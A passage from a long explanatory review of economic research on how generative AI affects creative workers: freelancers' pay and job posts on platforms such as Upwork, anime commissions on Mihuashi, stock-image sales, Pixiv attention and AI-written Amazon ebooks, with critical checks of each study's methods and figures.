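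Many people also think that work done with AI deserves less pay. In 13 studies with 4,956 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Penalty*, found that people paid workers less for using AI, whatever they thought of the quality of the result. This held for both real payments to gig workers and hypothetical ones. Participants cut pay partly because they thought the worker had made less effort. Similarly, in one experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, labelling art "AI-made" lowered people's estimates of its monetary value by 62 per cent and of the time it took to make by 77 per cent. Freelancers who tell clients they used AI therefore risk a lower fee, though hiding it risks losing the clients' trust.

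Employees are better protected from falling fees, but they have not gained much either. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including journalism and marketing, and linked their answers to official pay records. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots showed no measurable change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Even workers who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains earned no more.

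One reason is that there was little gain to share. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), an earlier version of the study, put the average time saving at 3 per cent, or about an hour in a Danish working week. Employers also seem to have received most of the gain, since 85 per cent of users spent saved time on other work tasks and fewer than 10 per cent spent it on extra breaks or leisure. The records cover only employees, and the models have improved greatly since 2024.

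### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Interviews can show how workers lose a productivity gain in negotiation. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Eleven worked in design and media, nine in marketing and writing, nine in software, and one on small website and posting tasks. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen reported both.

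Of the sixteen who expected replacement, eleven thought it threatened beginners, simple tasks or other trades rather than themselves. They saw using AI as a way to avoid being replaced.

Several people described falling prices. One former graphic designer said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now did it for one to three dollars. A marketer said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." A client could offer less for this reason even if they were wrong or had never tried it.

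Hasan calls this the *adoption bind*. Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the work looks easier and the price drops. The copywriters' £90 fee is an example. Hasan's evidence shows that this can happen, but not how often. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The former designer blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and template websites such as Canva. Most participants were also students, and established illustrators in London or New York may differ from them.

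### From producing to checking

Some clients now generate the first draft themselves and hire a person to correct it. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this reduces freelancers' skills as well as their income. Salaried staff can learn from colleagues and employer-funded training, while freelancers mostly learn through paid work. A content writer who spends her hours correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Clients also regard correction as work that almost anyone can do, and pay less for it. Rajpal expects the two problems to reinforce each other until AI can do the correcting too, by which point the freelancer will have lost the old skill without gaining a new one.

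There is a precedent in translation, where much of the market moved from commissioning translations to paying translators a lower rate to fix machine drafts as the technology improved. The lower rate is based on the assumption that fixing is quicker, but errors in fluent text are hard to spot. Suppose a client offers the copywriter £60 to correct a generated article instead of £150 to write one. She still earns £30 an hour if the job takes two hours, but only about £17 if she has to check every claim and it takes three and a half.

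Rajpal's position paper does not measure anyone's skill. The nearest evidence on writers is a survey of 403 writing professionals, *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026). Those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but did less to keep up their skills. Those who saw it as a rival practised more and were less satisfied. Those who strongly saw it as both reported high productivity and also kept practising. The survey was conducted only once and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show that AI caused anyone's skills to decline.

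Some evidence also points against deskilling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of call-centre workers who, during outages of their AI assistant, still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it, which suggests that they had learned something from it. It is uncertain whether this applies to writing, because a support worker using the assistant still conducts the conversation, while a copywriter who corrects AI drafts may never write one from scratch.

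### What adopters can gain

Supporters of the tool framing reply that people who learn to use AI can move into better work. The Danish study offers some support. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and users who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers did. Some users also took on new tasks. Of the new AI-related tasks, 42 per cent involved generating content or ideas, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy, and 35 per cent involved checking quality, ethics or compliance.

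This is weaker evidence for writers and illustrators than it first appears. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, so part of the 12 points is probably unrelated to AI. The shift was also strongest toward IT support and office work, and a journalist who earns more after moving into IT support no longer works in journalism.

Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging for people who want to stay in their trade. Workers who kept control of the core creative part of a task avoided most of the pay penalty, and contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced it. An illustrator who devises and draws a picture herself and uses AI only to resize it may therefore be able to defend her usual fee, though she saves less time than one who generates the whole picture.

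There is less evidence that AI helps creative workers win new clients. Zhou and Lee found that favourites were spread more evenly among adopters than among other artists, so lesser-known artists may get more attention, though attention does not necessarily bring commissions. Ju and Aral cite research in which AI help with résumés raised hiring of job seekers by 8 per cent. A freelancer might benefit similarly from a better-written pitch, at least until competitors improve theirs in the same way, since the client would still hire only one person.

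## What has happened to commissions and pay on freelance platforms?

Freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are websites where clients advertise short jobs and freelancers bid for them. Because most jobs are small, a client can stop hiring copywriters as soon as a chatbot writes well enough, and the change appears in the platform's records within weeks. Economists therefore looked there early for effects of AI on paid work. Most found that writers lost work relative to freelancers in other trades. The evidence on illustrators is more limited, and a study of a Chinese art platform found that orders and revenue rose.

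### Losses after ChatGPT and the first image generators

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, copyeditors and proofreaders with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less. For designers, image editors and artists, the researchers measured changes from April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which Midjourney followed that summer. These freelancers' jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent.

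Average earnings on the platform were $181 a month in the sample used for writers and $230 in the sample used for image workers, so a 5.2 per cent drop is small, about $9 and $12 respectively. But only 18 per cent of freelancers in the first sample started a job in a typical month. ChatGPT lowered a writer's chance of starting one by 1.2 percentage points, so most writers probably noticed no change in a given month, while a few missed a whole job.

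The earnings figure is also less certain than the fall in jobs. Without adjustments for freelancers' ratings and past work, the writers' loss of earnings shrinks to 3.5 per cent and could be due to chance, while the fall in jobs remains clear. There is a technical problem too. Most freelancers earn nothing in most months, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a substitute for logarithms whose results can change with the unit of currency. The losses were still growing when the data ended, according to the researchers' own summary, Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*

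Job posts measure clients' demand more directly than freelancers' earnings do. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analyzed 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. They compared "automation-prone" work (writing, software and engineering) with "manual-intensive" work (data entry, audio and video services). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts had fallen by 21 per cent relative to manual ones, and writing posts by 30 per cent. After the release of image generators, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent relative to manual ones.

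Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, used more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023, also from an unnamed platform. They sorted the posts into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for. With help from GPT-4o, they labelled a cluster "substitutable" if a non-expert with a chatbot could do the work about as well as an expert, "complementary" if the work still needed an expert but a chatbot could halve the time, and "unaffected" otherwise. Only 12 clusters were substitutable, mostly in writing and translation. Posts in these fell by 24 per cent relative to unaffected clusters, even though total demand on the platform grew. Complementary clusters showed no clear change overall, but posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled.

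All these percentages are relative changes. The table sets them beside the actual changes in posts, using averages that the two studies report.

| Study and type of work | Actual change in posts | Change in comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues, writing | −39% | −12% | −30% |
| Demirci and colleagues, graphic design | −30% | −14% | −18% |
| Teutloff and colleagues, substitutable work | −11% | +17% | −24% |

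In Demirci and colleagues' data, the manual jobs were also disappearing, so the relative figure understates how much less work there was for writers than before. It may also understate the effect of AI, since chatbots can do some data entry. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, more than half of the gap comes from growth in other work. (They put the actual fall at 7 per cent, by subtracting 17 from 24, but the two changes have to be multiplied: 1.17 × 0.76 is 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent.)

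The result for image work is weaker than the one for writing. Demirci and colleagues' averages give a country with a handful of posts as much weight as the United States. When every post counts equally, graphic design and 3D modelling grew from 27.6 to 30.2 per cent of all posts after image generators arrived, and manual work grew from 12.2 to 13.5 per cent. Both shares rose by about a tenth, so there was almost no fall in image work relative to manual work. With the same weighting, writing's share still fell, from 10.0 to 7.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while the manual share rose.

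Teutloff and colleagues' study cannot show how generative AI affected illustrators, because they classed illustration and graphic design as unaffected. That was reasonable for a study of ChatGPT, which could not generate images when it was released. Dropping the graphic design clusters barely changed their estimates for writing.

### Which jobs disappeared, and who lost them

Job posts fell most for short, formulaic texts. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that posts for companies' "About us" pages fell by 59 per cent relative to unaffected work, and posts for property descriptions and other real-estate writing by 52 per cent. Posts for blog writing, the largest of the affected clusters, fell by 20 per cent, and those for translation between western European languages by 23 per cent. Posts for fiction, editing and explainer-video scripts did not fall significantly. Estimates for single clusters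 are noisy, but job length supports the same pattern, since the fall was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less.

Small jobs matter to beginners, who need a few completed contracts and good reviews before clients will trust them with a large one. Yet clients did not single out beginners when they cut back on writing. In substitutable work, posts for novices fell by 17 per cent and posts for experienced freelancers by 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In complementary work, posts for novices fell by 15 per cent relative to unaffected work, while posts for experienced freelancers hardly changed. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' junior staff now use AI to do work that novice freelancers used to do.

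A strong record did not protect freelancers either. Hui and colleagues found that writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about 4 per cent of their jobs and 13 per cent of their earnings, compared with 2 and 5 per cent for writers without it. Among image workers the badge made no clear difference, but those who had earned more before April 2022 lost more afterwards. The researchers suggest that top freelancers may do work that AI replaces more easily, or that weaker freelancers may have been more likely to adopt AI and benefit from it. Top freelancers may also have suffered because they kept charging high prices when a cheap alternative appeared.

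The finding that top freelancers were hit hardest is less certain. Hui and colleagues saw the badges only in April 2023, when some freelancers might already have gained or lost them because of AI. People who rarely found work also had little work to lose. And the data leave out anyone who had closed their account by then. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of a design platform where lower-tier designers left and more capable ones moved to complex tasks once image generators threatened their work. If the same happened on Upwork, the weakest freelancers' losses would be missing from the data, and top freelancers would look worse off by comparison.

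### A Chinese platform where orders rose

In October 2022, hackers stole and published an image model belonging to NovelAI, a company that sold AI-generated anime pictures by subscription. Few people in China had access to image generators before the leak, but afterwards anyone with a suitable computer could run the model for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where clients commission artists. The researchers collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and compared *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with wallpapers, which the researchers thought the model could not produce well.

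The researchers report that the average price of a *tachie* fell by 64 per cent while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. These figures cannot all be right, because the reported changes in price and orders would reduce revenue by a fifth (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The researchers read changes in logarithms as percentages, which is roughly accurate only for small changes. Converted properly, their estimates are a 47 per cent fall in price, a 235 per cent rise in orders and a 76 per cent rise in revenue. Revenue therefore still rose, and by more than they claim.

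Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 per cent of orders after it and received 98 per cent of the revenue, so the extra work did not go to new artists. The growth came mainly from personal orders, in which the buyer may not use the picture commercially. Commercial orders rose much less, and their price fell by only about 9 per cent.

Artists on Mihuashi may have gained orders while freelancers elsewhere lost them because they sell to a different kind of buyer. The difference between pictures and text cannot fully explain the gap, since Hui and colleagues found losses among image workers too. In the earlier example of the illustrator, paid work grew when the elasticity of demand was above 1. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply an elasticity of about 1.9, if the lower price caused all the extra orders. That is plausible for fans who want portraits of their favourite characters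 and can always think of another, whereas a company needs only one "About us" page even if the price falls.

This explains why cheaper drawings would attract more buyers, but not why buyers would pay an artist when the model was free. Zhang and colleagues answer that clients ask for repeated small changes, which the model could not make by itself. Installing the model also took some technical skill, while ChatGPT needed only a web browser. For both reasons, Mihuashi's artists could use AI more easily than their clients could. That advantage has probably shrunk, because current image generators run in a browser and can edit a picture from a description of the change.

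Another possibility is that AI did not cause the increase. Zhang and colleagues compared one type of picture with one other, so anything else that affected *tachie* orders that autumn would count as an effect of the leak. Their standard errors, which should show the margin of error, are almost zero because two categories are too few to calculate them meaningfully. The estimates for personal orders also imply a rise from fewer than ten a week to well over a hundred. A free image model might have caused that, but so might a promotion or a change in how the platform classified orders.

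Even if the leak caused the boom, more revenue for artists as a group does not mean better pay for their time. An artist who used to charge 1,000 yuan for a drawing would have received about 530 after the leak. Her hourly income would have risen only if AI let her finish in less than 53 per cent of the time. Nobody recorded how many hours artists worked. The prices in the study are also the lower end of clients' posted budgets, not what artists received.

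### What the data from 2024 to 2026 add

More recent data suggest that the losses in writing have continued. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed job category won 7.0 per cent fewer contracts relative to those in a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6 per cent.

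These figures describe the extremes of the exposure scale, on which translation is the most exposed category. The average freelancer was about a third of the way up the scale, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 2 per cent. The scale counts only tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up (the E1 label described earlier). It excludes image generators, so the study provides much more evidence about writers than about illustrators.

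Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied how clients choose freelancers. They used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win each quarter: the freelancer's self-description, education and work history, reviews, and hourly rate. They ran the prediction with all sixteen combinations of the four and calculated the average contribution of each kind. Then they checked whether these contributions had changed more in exposed categories than in others.

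In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three kinds of profile information to predicted demand fell by 7.8 per cent relative to an unexposed category, while the hourly rate's contribution rose by 1.1 per cent. The fall is partly automatic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand and so had to fall in total when demand fell. The rise is more informative because it goes against that overall fall, but it is small, and price had already begun to shift slightly before ChatGPT.

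The evidence suggests that clients are giving price more weight because they want bargains, rather than because they treat a high rate as a sign of quality. In the last four quarters, the gap in demand between freelancers with above-average and below-average rates shifted by 7.9 per cent in favour of the cheaper ones, again comparing the most exposed category with an unexposed one. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the shift was 3.2 per cent and could be due to chance. The advantage of having a strong profile also shrank, by 6.2 per cent over the whole period and 10.3 per cent in the last four quarters. Siddiq and Zhang call this *commoditization*, meaning that clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose on price. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that a good reputation offered little protection.

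*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) extends the record of job posts to June 2026. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancing can thrive together. Even so, they report that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as all posts between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The table shows how the share of posts changed over the following year, with the earlier shares calculated from the changes they report.

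| Category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writing's share of posts fell fastest, illustration's fell somewhat, and design's barely changed. Shares do not show whether the number of posts in a category rose or fell, and there is no comparison group to separate AI from other causes. Chin and colleagues checked whether the categories that lost share were those people often use ChatGPT for. Between 2023 and 2025, 43 of 63 categories fitted that pattern, with either heavy use and a falling share or light use and a rising one. The other 20 did not,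 which suggests that AI explains only part of the change.

Upwork had described its own data more positively a year earlier. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work on the platform and creating demand for AI-related jobs. Those jobs don't necessarily help the people who lost work. A copywriter who loses blog commissions, for example, can't easily take a job connecting a chatbot to a company's software.

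### Fewer jobs or lower fees?

On the western platforms, freelancers seem to have lost more from having fewer jobs available than from lower advertised pay. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the budgets clients posted for substitutable work, though their best estimate was a fall of about 12 per cent. Applicants per post rose by 22 per cent, almost entirely because there were fewer posts.

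In the published version of their paper, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) report that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise in this way without anyone being paid more. Suppose clients post eight small writing jobs at $50 and two large ones at $300, so the average is $100. If they then use AI for six of the small jobs, the average for the remaining four is $175, but writers' total income has fallen from $1,000 to $700.

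Pay figures for jobs that involve AI call for similar caution. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were 52 per cent higher for AI-related posts than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 per cent more hours. The extra money mostly paid for larger projects rather than higher rates.

Posted budgets and rates can also miss discounts agreed in private messages. In interviews in Bangladesh, Hasan found that clients used AI as an argument for paying less. Siddiq and Zhang found that work moved toward cheaper freelancers, which suggests that average pay could also fall without anyone lowering their rate.

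### What platform records miss

In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. If clients would never have filled most of the posts that disappeared, freelancers lost less paid work than the drop in posts would suggest. Studies of completed contracts avoid this problem but usually cover only freelancers who stayed on the platform. Siddiq and Zhang's sample, for example, contains freelancers who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. It excludes anyone who deleted their account in between, so the true losses may be larger.

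Freelancers who stay on a platform can also change trade. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes research by Yiu, Seamans and Raj on 312,143 freelancers. Those already active before ChatGPT submitted between 51 and 62 per cent fewer bids after its release, although total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady. Freelancers in copywriting and translation were especially likely to move into other kinds of work. Some turnover is normal on any platform, but these moves complicate comparisons between trades. If displaced writers compete for data-entry jobs and lower earnings there, researchers who compare writers with data-entry workers will underestimate the effect of AI on writers.

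Work can also leave the platform without disappearing. A client who likes a writer may hire her directly next time, and the platform's records will show a lost customer. Hui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that few freelancers use several platforms and that clients seldom switch between online and offline hiring. Direct hiring could also explain the results only if it increased more among writers than among other freelancers after November 2022, and there is no obvious reason why it would have.

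The platforms also cover only part of these trades, which is a more serious limit. About one in six freelancers in Hui and colleagues' samples lived in the United States, and average earnings of about $200 a month suggest that many had other income. Novelists rarely find publishers on Upwork, and picture-book illustrators often work through agents. The findings apply best to small commercial jobs for clients who have never met the freelancer, where AI can probably replace freelancers most easily.

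Most of the figures also reflect older AI models. The studies by Hui, Demirci, Teutloff, Zhang and their colleagues all use data that end in 2023, when image generators often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and could not spell. Siddiq and Zhang's larger estimates for 2025 and early 2026 suggest that the effect on writers has grown, although wider use of AI could explain the growth just as well as better models could. For illustrators, the only figures here from after 2023 are Upwork's shares of job posts, which do not measure earnings.

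## What happens when AI-made images and books are sold beside human-made ones?

*Crowding out* is a fall in the production or sale of human-made works because AI-made works enter the same market. For example, a photographer who sells through a stock-image library has no client who could dismiss her, but she sells fewer pictures if buyers begin to choose AI-made ones. Crowding out can also affect self-published novelists and artists who post pictures online to attract paying subscribers. These people sell finished work, so job posts on freelance platforms provide little evidence about them.

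*Market dilution* is the related claim that works lose sales or attention when many competing works arrive, even if most of the newcomers are mediocre. US courts have also begun to consider it as a legal harm. Suppose 100 human-written novels earn £1,000 each, and then 200 AI-written novels are published and earn £100 each. If readers buy the new books with extra money, the human novels still earn £1,000 each, although the average across all 300 books falls to £400. If readers spend no more than before, the human novels earn only £800 each, and the overall average is £333. The average falls steeply in both cases, but human authors lose money only in the second, so researchers have to measure human-made works separately to find out whether AI has harmed their authors.

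### A stock-image site that admitted AI

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites, with almost half a billion pictures and videos. They treated each search keyword as a market. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, but for legal reasons it kept AI images out of markets for pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences to compare markets that admitted AI images with those that did not.

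The site suits such a study for two other reasons. Buyers and researchers can see which images are AI-made, so nobody has to rely on detection software. The site also charges the same price for every image, so AI sellers cannot win customers by undercutting human artists.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same project. The table compares the two versions. The 2025 figure for non-AI images is calculated from that version's monthly numbers.

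| Change relative to markets without AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All images produced | +78% | +136% |
| All active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Non-AI images produced | about −13% | −15% |
| Active non-AI artists | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Non-AI sales | substantial fall | −28% |

Both versions show a growing market in which human artists sold less. The estimated growth in production and sales roughly doubled from one version to the other, so it is uncertain how much the market grew. The estimates for human artists changed much less.

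The 2026 figures imply that for every 100 images that would have sold without AI, 182 sold with it, 72 made by humans and 110 by AI. About a quarter of the AI sales (28 of 110) therefore replaced human sales, and the rest were additional. This calculation is rough because it combines separate estimates, but it shows how human artists could lose more than a quarter of their sales while the market grew by about four-fifths.

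The remaining non-AI artists seem to have worked harder for the same result. Non-AI sales and the number of non-AI artists fell by almost the same proportion, so sales per artist barely changed, but each artist produced about a fifth more images on average (0.85 ÷ 0.71 = 1.20). Some artists who left the non-AI count may have switched to AI rather than quit, and images by people who have stopped uploading can still sell.

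In the 2025 version, human artists lost more ground in markets for pictures without people. A picture of a recognisable person needs a signed release from the model, which is harder to supply for a generated face. In the smallest markets, production shifted almost entirely to AI. The 2026 version adds that AI images tend to resemble one another and that human artists responded by moving into niches. AI could take over the smallest markets while human artists moved into niches, because a rarely searched keyword is different from an unusual style.

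The comparison is also weaker because artists can move between markets. If some of those who lost sales to AI began photographing branded products instead, they raised human production in the markets that banned AI, and the estimated losses elsewhere are too large. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so part of the growth in total sales may come from subscribers who used more of their allowance without paying more.

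### Lost attention on Pixiv

Many artists show their work free of charge and earn money from the audience it attracts. Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, has more than 100 million registered users. They can view pictures for free, while artists sell subscriptions to additional work and accept paid requests. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined what happened there after NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. (This was the model that hackers stole that month and that artists on the Chinese commission platform then used.)

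By November, AI had produced about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics. The generator drew a character slightly differently each time, which hardly matters in a single picture but is a serious flaw in a comic, where characters need to look the same throughout. Kim, Jin and Lee therefore compared established illustrators with established comic artists, using every post on the site from April 2021 to March 2023.

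Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the established artists switched mainly to AI. Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers, who each posted about 15 a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. The people who gained a powerful tool in this market were mostly not the artists already working in it.

Established illustrators posted 10.1 per cent less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. For the average illustrator, that is about one fewer picture every six months. Illustrators whose posts mostly linked to sites where they sold work cut back by 14.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for the others. The most prolific 1 per cent posted about 15 per cent less, while the least active half posted 7 per cent more, perhaps because some of them used AI for sketches or details. Earlier studies of popular or highly productive artists found falls of 21 to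 38 per cent. Kim, Jin and Lee think those figures may overstate the effect on artists in general.

The loss of attention was larger. Bookmarks, which users add to save a picture to their collection, fell by 28.5 to 32.4 per cent per illustration relative to comics. AI pictures competed with human illustrations for bookmarks, receiving an average of 63 a month in their first few months online, compared with 75 for human illustrations.

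Kim, Jin and Lee also found strong evidence that artists lost more attention where AI images were more common, but only weak evidence that they posted less. They compared franchises such as *Pokémon* and *Genshin Impact*, since much of the art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games, comics and television series. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A score of 0.5 means that one AI picture arrived for every two pictures that artists used to post. By their estimates, bookmarks per post fell about 45 per cent further in a franchise with that score than in one with no AI pictures. Uploads fell about 7 per cent further, but this difference could be due to chance.

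Some artists may have stopped posting in protest or to keep their pictures out of training data. That could explain fewer uploads, but not why each remaining picture attracted fewer bookmarks. A more serious problem is that viewers tired of AI illustrations may have turned to comics and bookmarked those instead, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the illustrators' loss. Illustrations had also begun to lag behind comics in the two months before the launch, a lag the researchers attribute partly to an unusually large comics fair that August.

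Nobody measured these artists' incomes. On the Chinese platform, orders for anime portraits rose in the same months, so an artist who loses viewers on one site does not necessarily lose customers on another. The most exposed illustrators on Pixiv used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. The data end before Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023. Comics are probably less protected now because image generators can keep a character's appearance more consistent.

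### Three times as many books

Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but does not tell buyers, so researchers have to use detection software to identify these books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest in 2022.

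In 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books, the AI-text detector Pangram found almost no AI text in those released before 2023. The share of new books containing some rose to 30 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and over 60 per cent in 2025. The growth in releases offers a rough check on these results. If AI accounts for all the growth since 2022, two-thirds of new books should contain AI text once releases have tripled, which is close to what Pangram found.

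Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings as a stand-in for sales, adjusted for how long each book had been available. They found that books with AI text attracted 61 per cent fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and month. Most of the gap arose because beginners and less successful writers adopted AI more often. When the researchers compared books by the same author, 35 to 40 per cent of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed each year.

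Human-written books did not become fewer or less popular. Authors who had published before LLMs arrived released more books from 2024 onwards, and *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the latest version of the study, reports that their output without AI stayed stable. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced established authors. This finding contrasts with the results for images, but it concerns the number of books and ratings, not income. An author who earns less from each book may publish more to compensate, like the copywriter whose fee per article fell.

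### How much money AI books take

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured sales and revenue for a sample of 14,419 ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026. Almost all were self-published, in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched each book to daily Amazon sales data supplied by a major publisher. The sample excludes books that never reached the top 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking; these had practically no sales.

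The table shows how revenue was divided during each book's launch, meaning any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% | 115 |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 95 |
| More than 25% of the book | 20.0% | 11.3% | 57 |

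A book with more than 25 per cent AI text earned about half as much as one with none. Books with more than 50 per cent AI text made up 15 per cent of titles and 7.1 per cent of revenue. But books above the 25 per cent cutoff went from almost none of the copies sold in early 2023 to about a fifth in the second quarter of 2026.

A few authors did very well. The most successful pen name earned $1.7 million from eight such books in a year, before Amazon's commission. The best-selling single title sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. Many others used AI without becoming more productive. Of 824 authors who had released at least one book with substantial AI text, only 311 published more books per month afterwards. (An author with several pen names counts as several people, so these figures may understate how much some individuals produce.)

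### Did revenue per book really fall?

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026. Quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold and unit sales grew 7.3-fold, so the average selling title earned 54 per cent less revenue and sold 62 per cent fewer copies.

The 54 per cent does not measure authors' losses, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. In the first quarter, every book in it was less than three months old, but by the first quarter of 2026 some had been out for three years. Because of how the sample was built, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold over 13 quarters even if the rate of publication had stayed the same. It grew 38.3-fold, so the average number of releases per quarter was about 2.9 times the number in the first quarter. AI may well explain much of that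 increase in releases.

Revenue per title can fall for the same reason. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns £100 in its first quarter, £40 in its second and £20 in every quarter after that. Average revenue per book is £100 in the first quarter. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn £36,000, or about £28 each. The average has fallen by 72 per cent, although each new book still earns as much as new books did at the start.

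The launch figures avoid this problem because they compare books of the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 with books released in 2025, including every book that sold at least one copy during its launch. Average launch revenue fell in six of the eight genre groups, and in seven when only books with no detected AI text were counted. The second result is the best evidence of dilution, because poor sales of AI books cannot by themselves lower the average for human-written ones.

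Average earnings from human-written books can fall even if established authors lose no sales. If more beginners published human-written books in 2025, their low earnings would pull the average down. Reimers and Waldfogel found no growth in the overall number of human-written books, which makes this less likely, but self-published fiction may differ. Some of the genre groups are also small. Science fiction makes up 3.1 per cent of the sample, or roughly 450 books over more than three years, so a single bestseller could noticeably change its average.

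Detection errors could also affect the result. In tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human texts and missed 0.14 per cent of AI texts. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when software checks a novel in many short passages. If each passage had a separate 0.04 per cent chance of a false alarm, a human-written novel of 300 passages would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one, which would move it out of the "no AI text" group. Very few human-written novels would reach the 25 per cent cutoff by mistake.

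AI text that Pangram misses is a bigger concern, since people who sell AI books have a reason to disguise them. If Pangram missed more AI books in 2025 than in 2023, the books classed as human would include more low earners, and their average earnings would fall even if no human author lost a sale. If a fifth of the "human" books from 2025 were really AI books that earned half as much as the rest, the average would fall by about 10 per cent. Detection error could therefore explain a modest decline but probably not a large one. Pangram also can't tell whether an author used AI to plot a book that she then wrote herself.

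The study has no control group of similar books without AI competition. Readers may have spent less on new self-published fiction in 2025 for other reasons, such as tighter budgets or a preference for older books, which the sample leaves out. Dilution alone also would not explain why launch revenue rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, before it fell below its 2023 level.

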